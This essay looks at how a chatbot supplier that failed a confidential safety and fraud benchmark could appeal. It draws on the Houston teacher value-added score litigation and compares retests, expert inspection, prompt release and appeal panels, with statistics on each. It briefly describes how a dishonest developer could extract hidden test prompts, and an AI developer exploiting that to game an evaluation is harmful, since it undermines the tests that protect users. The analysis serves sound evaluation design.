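The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and so risked losing their jobs without the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires. The judge rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too irrational or too vague to use. The case never produced a final ruling on the system because the district settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The teachers' national union, the AFT, says the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

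The judge was lenient about whether the scores measured good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", but much stricter about whether a teacher could find a mistake in a particular score. The opinion relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. No urine samples remained for them to test independently, which an appeal court held was unfair.

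The court didn't require SAS to reveal its software. It said the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". If a court treated the fraud test the same way, the agency would have to stop relying on the grade, and the supplier still wouldn't see the prompts.

The school district had also argued that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. The judge didn't believe this, because the district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. An agency that rejects every chatbot rated below "Good" would have the same difficulty arguing that the score is only one factor.

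The teachers had a stronger legal position than a bidder, though. Their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs, while a company usually has no such interest in a contract it hasn't won. The pensions supplier might have one if the agency cancelled its existing contract because of a new grade. The constitutional argument also wouldn't work against a private bank.

### Remedies for a failed supplier

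None of these laws or rulings clearly entitles the supplier to see the 31 prompts it failed. The agency and the test's makers could still agree on an appeal procedure and describe it in the tender documents.

| Remedy | What it could correct | Cost to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Retest on 1,000 unused prompts | Bad luck with the first set | All 1,000 reach the developer's servers |
| Inspection by a neutral expert | The grader's mistakes and faulty prompts | One outsider reads about 50 prompts |
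| Release of the failed prompts | The same faults, and weaknesses in the chatbot | The makers have to replace 31 prompts |
| Appeal panel | Any of these faults, and unclear rules | Several outsiders read more prompts with each appeal |

A retest keeps people from seeing the prompts if the developer deletes them, but it gives the supplier another chance to get lucky. Suppose the grader would flag 3.1% of the chatbot's responses in the long run and the reference system's rate stays at 2.0%. The chatbot would then have about a 40% chance of getting a "Good" on new prompts, and an almost 80% chance of getting at least one in three retests. The makers should therefore combine the old and new results instead of replacing the old ones.

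They would also have to test the version that failed, because the supplier may have improved its chatbot since then. Other bidders could object that only one company got a second attempt. And if the grader tends to fail long refusals, it will probably do so again.

An expert can find that kind of mistake by reading the responses. Suppose the expert decides that ten of the supplier's 31 flags were wrong. That leaves 21 violations to the reference system's 20, a ratio of 1.05, and the chatbot seems to deserve a "Good". But if ten of the reference system's flags were also wrong, the correct ratio is 21 to 10, or 2.1, and the "Fair" was right.

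A supplier that saw only its own failures could honestly believe that it lost the contract because of the grader. The expert therefore has to read all 51 flagged responses. Otherwise, an appeal could raise a grade but never lower it, and every supplier with a disappointing grade would appeal.

Detroit Edison's offer is a good model for this remedy. Because the Court worried about enforcement, the expert should sign an agreement with a real penalty for leaks. The expert also shouldn't work for any developer whose systems take the test. The supplier would still have to accept the expert's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

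Releasing the failed prompts would let the supplier judge for itself and repair its chatbot, but a dishonest developer could exploit this by submitting a chatbot with no safety training, failing 600 prompts and asking to see them all. The makers could limit the damage by releasing ten failed prompts at random. If ten of the supplier's 31 flags were mistakes, the sample would include at least one mistake more than 99% of the time, and the supplier would then have good grounds for a full inspection.

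Supervised reading would be safer than giving the supplier copies. New York Education Law's *Test subject review of computerized test* requires certain test makers to let people review their questions and answers, and a benchmark's makers could offer this in a room without phones or computers. The supplier's staff would still remember the general idea of some prompts, so the makers should retire whatever they show and replace it with prompts of similar difficulty. Chatbots tend to fail the harder prompts, so replacing those with ordinary ones would make the test easier with each appeal.

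An appeal panel could hear from both sides and settle questions that an expert on fraud might not, such as whether a usable scam message is acceptable in a story. It could also publish its reasons so that suppliers would know the rule in future. But a standing panel would gradually learn the test. After 20 appeals like this one, its members could have read up to 640 of the 1,000 prompts. The makers could rotate the members, but new ones might decide similar cases differently.

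For most purchases, inspection by an expert looks like the best first step, because the expert can correct the grader's mistakes and only one person sees the prompts. A panel makes more sense when many suppliers dispute the same rule.

The agency could also prevent many appeals if it did not reject chatbots over such narrow margins. With 31 flags against 20, sampling error alone gives the ratio a range of about 0.9 to 2.7. Even with 12,000 prompts and the same violation rates, the range would be about 1.3 to 1.8, which includes the boundary at 1.5. The agency could announce in advance that it will treat such results as borderline and decide them on other evidence, such as its own trial of the chatbot.
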